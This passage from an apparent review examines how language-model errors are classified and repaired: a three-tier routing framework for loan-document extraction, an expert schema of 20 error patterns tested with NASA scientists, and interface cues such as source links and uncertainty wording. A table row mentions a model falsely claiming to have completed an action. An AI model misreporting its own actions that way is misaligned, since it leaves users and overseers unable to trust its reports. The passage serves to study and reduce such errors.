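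### Sending errors to different repairs

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, proposed a framework in January 2026 that assigns a suspected error to one of three tiers based on its presumed cause rather than its visible type. They illustrate it with software that extracts names, dates and amounts from loan documents.

| Tier | Presumed problem | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
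| Model | Poor calibration or too much randomness | High entropy, or disagreement between repeated answers | Adjust the confidence scores, or keep the answer that most runs agree on |
| Context | Vague instructions or too little information about the document | An extracted field that doesn't match its description, or inconsistent reasoning | Rewrite the prompt or summarise the context |
| Data | Missing or outdated information | A conflict with a database or another source | Retrieve the information, or fine-tune on verified examples |

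If the error remains after a repair, the system passes it to the next tier or to a person.

The idea is sensible because different errors respond to different repairs, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of 14 methods suggests. But a warning sign rarely identifies the cause. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, which looks like a problem for the model tier, but it needs a repair from the data tier.

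One of Pesaranghader and Li's examples has the same ambiguity. A model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, and a search returns 5.00%. Pesaranghader and Li attribute the conflict to outdated knowledge or to a failure to use retrieved information. Retrieving the current rate should help if the model's knowledge is outdated. But if the model failed to use retrieved information, it may already have had the right document, and retrieving it again would achieve little.

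Some of the repairs also do less than their place in the table suggests. Temperature scaling, a common way to adjust confidence, divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by a constant before turning them into probabilities. As Pesaranghader and Li point out, this doesn't change the order of the tokens. If the model's first choice for a borrower's name is wrong, it remains the first choice. The lower confidence can prompt a person to check the name, but the person has to correct it. Fine-tuning in the data tier has a different risk, since learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned.

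Pesaranghader and Li say they aim to identify probable causes of each error, not one definite cause. Their case study lists benefits such as fewer hallucinations and better accuracy without measuring them, so it can't show that the routing works. A fair test would randomly assign errors to either the routed repair or a fixed sequence, such as repeating the question first and then searching for a source if the answers disagree or look doubtful. The diagnosis would add nothing if the fixed sequence corrected as many errors with the same resources.

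### What experts overlooked

People can use the types as a checklist. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, developed one for scientists who use a language model to answer questions about research papers. Their model, Mixtral 8x7B, received passages from the papers and instructions to answer only from them. Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. From these 68 question-answer pairs and later interviews, the team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories:

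| Category | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The answer misreads what the paper found |
| Hallucination | The answer cites a table 19 in a paper with four tables |
| Incomplete answer | The answer leaves out the paper's main point |
| Question interpretation | Asked how a device is made, the model describes what it is used for |
| Synthesis | The answer discusses each paper separately instead of comparing them |
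| Formatting | The answer is far too long |
| System failure | The search component doesn't supply the relevant passage |

The schema is broader than most definitions of hallucination because it includes answers that are entirely true but don't help the user, such as a list of a device's uses when the user asked how to make it. In a hallucination similar to the PGGB case, the model was asked about "BVI noise", expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and based the rest of its explanation on the wrong term.

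Ten further scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the schema. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they first commented freely on the answers and then went through 34 questions based on the schema. The table gives the number of scientists who reported some of the patterns at each stage:

| Error pattern | Unaided | With the schema |
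|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented or altered citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |

The second column seems to count new reports, since it shows zero for a pattern that all ten scientists had already noticed. The scientists were good at spotting substantive errors in their own field without help, but they rarely noticed false citations. Only one of the ten deliberately checked whether the full references were correct. Another found a citation error by chance, because it involved the scientist's own name.

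The most interesting result is the rise from one to eight in the number of scientists who found citation errors, but the paper's text names only five who did so with the schema, so the gain may be smaller. Every participant also used the schema second, after reading all the answers once, and there was no comparison group. Some would probably have found more errors on a second reading without the schema. Having half of the participants reread the answers without it could have separated the two effects.

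But a second reading alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should also have turned up more invented terms and numbers, and no additional scientists reported either. The schema included a direct question about citations, which a reader can check mechanically, and that may be why it helped with citations. However, the researchers counted the scientists who reported each type of error, not the errors themselves. They didn't establish how many errors of each type the answers contained, so there may have been few invented numbers left to find.

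The participants found the 34 questions tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore suggest that software check citations, page numbers and notation, leaving people to judge whether an answer has missed the main point. They also suggest showing experts mainly the types they each tend to miss. Both ideas are reasonable given the results, but the team has not tested either. The results are also a poor guide to how well ordinary readers would do, because the participants were ten scientists reading about their own papers, and most readers would not recognise a misinterpretation so easily.

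### Warnings, doubt and links to sources

A warning under every answer doesn't show readers which sentence to check or how to check it. The verification website in Liao and Sundar's experiment made readers more sceptical, but many didn't use it. A check that appears automatically beside the claim would avoid that problem, although readers might still ignore it.

Wording that expresses doubt may also reduce over-reliance on a model, as clear descriptions of uncertainty did in recent research cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. Some of their own participants praised the system for reporting that it couldn't read a figure, while others found such messages frustrating when they expected a definite answer.

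An interface's warnings are useful only if they appear on the right facts. Suppose an interface marks every fact with high semantic entropy. For the hypothetical model B, it would mark at most 10 wrong facts and leave 35 unmarked. A reader who assumed that someone had checked the unmarked facts would be more likely to believe those 35 than if there were no marks. The interface would need to explain that a mark means "the model's answers varied" and that an unmarked answer can still be wrong.

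Links to sources have a similar limit. A working link shows that a paper or court case exists, but not that the model reported it correctly. A link to the exact passage would make misreporting easier to spot.

The next table matches cues to hallucination types. "Tested" means that researchers observed readers using the cue or a similar one, and "proposal" means that the design is based on the nature of the error.

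| Type of error | Suitable cue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered reference | A checklist question about the citation | Tested on ten scientists, without a comparison group |
| Invented or altered reference | An automatic search for the title and authors, with the result beside the reference | Proposal |
| Misreported source | A link that opens the relevant passage next to the claim | Proposal |
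| Wrong fact that changes between samples | The competing answers, with a note that they varied | Proposal; the detector works for this type |
| Wrong fact that stays the same | A fact check from an outside source | Tested as a separate website, which many readers didn't use |
| Value missing from a supplied document | A note that the document doesn't contain it | Proposal; many models can already hold back in such cases |
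| False claim of a completed action | A log of the tools that the model used | Proposal |

The interface doesn't need all 11 of HAD's types or all 20 patterns in the expert schema. If two types lead to the same check, confusing them does no harm. HAD often confuses recall errors with inference errors, for example, but the reader needs an outside source to check either one. Labeling a wrong fact as correct matters much more, because the reader then sees no cue to check it.

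A good trial would show all readers the same answers, with known errors of several types, but give some readers a general warning and others cues matched to the type of error. The answers should also include many correct statements, because cues that make readers reject more errors could also make them reject more true statements, and counting only the errors caught would not show this.
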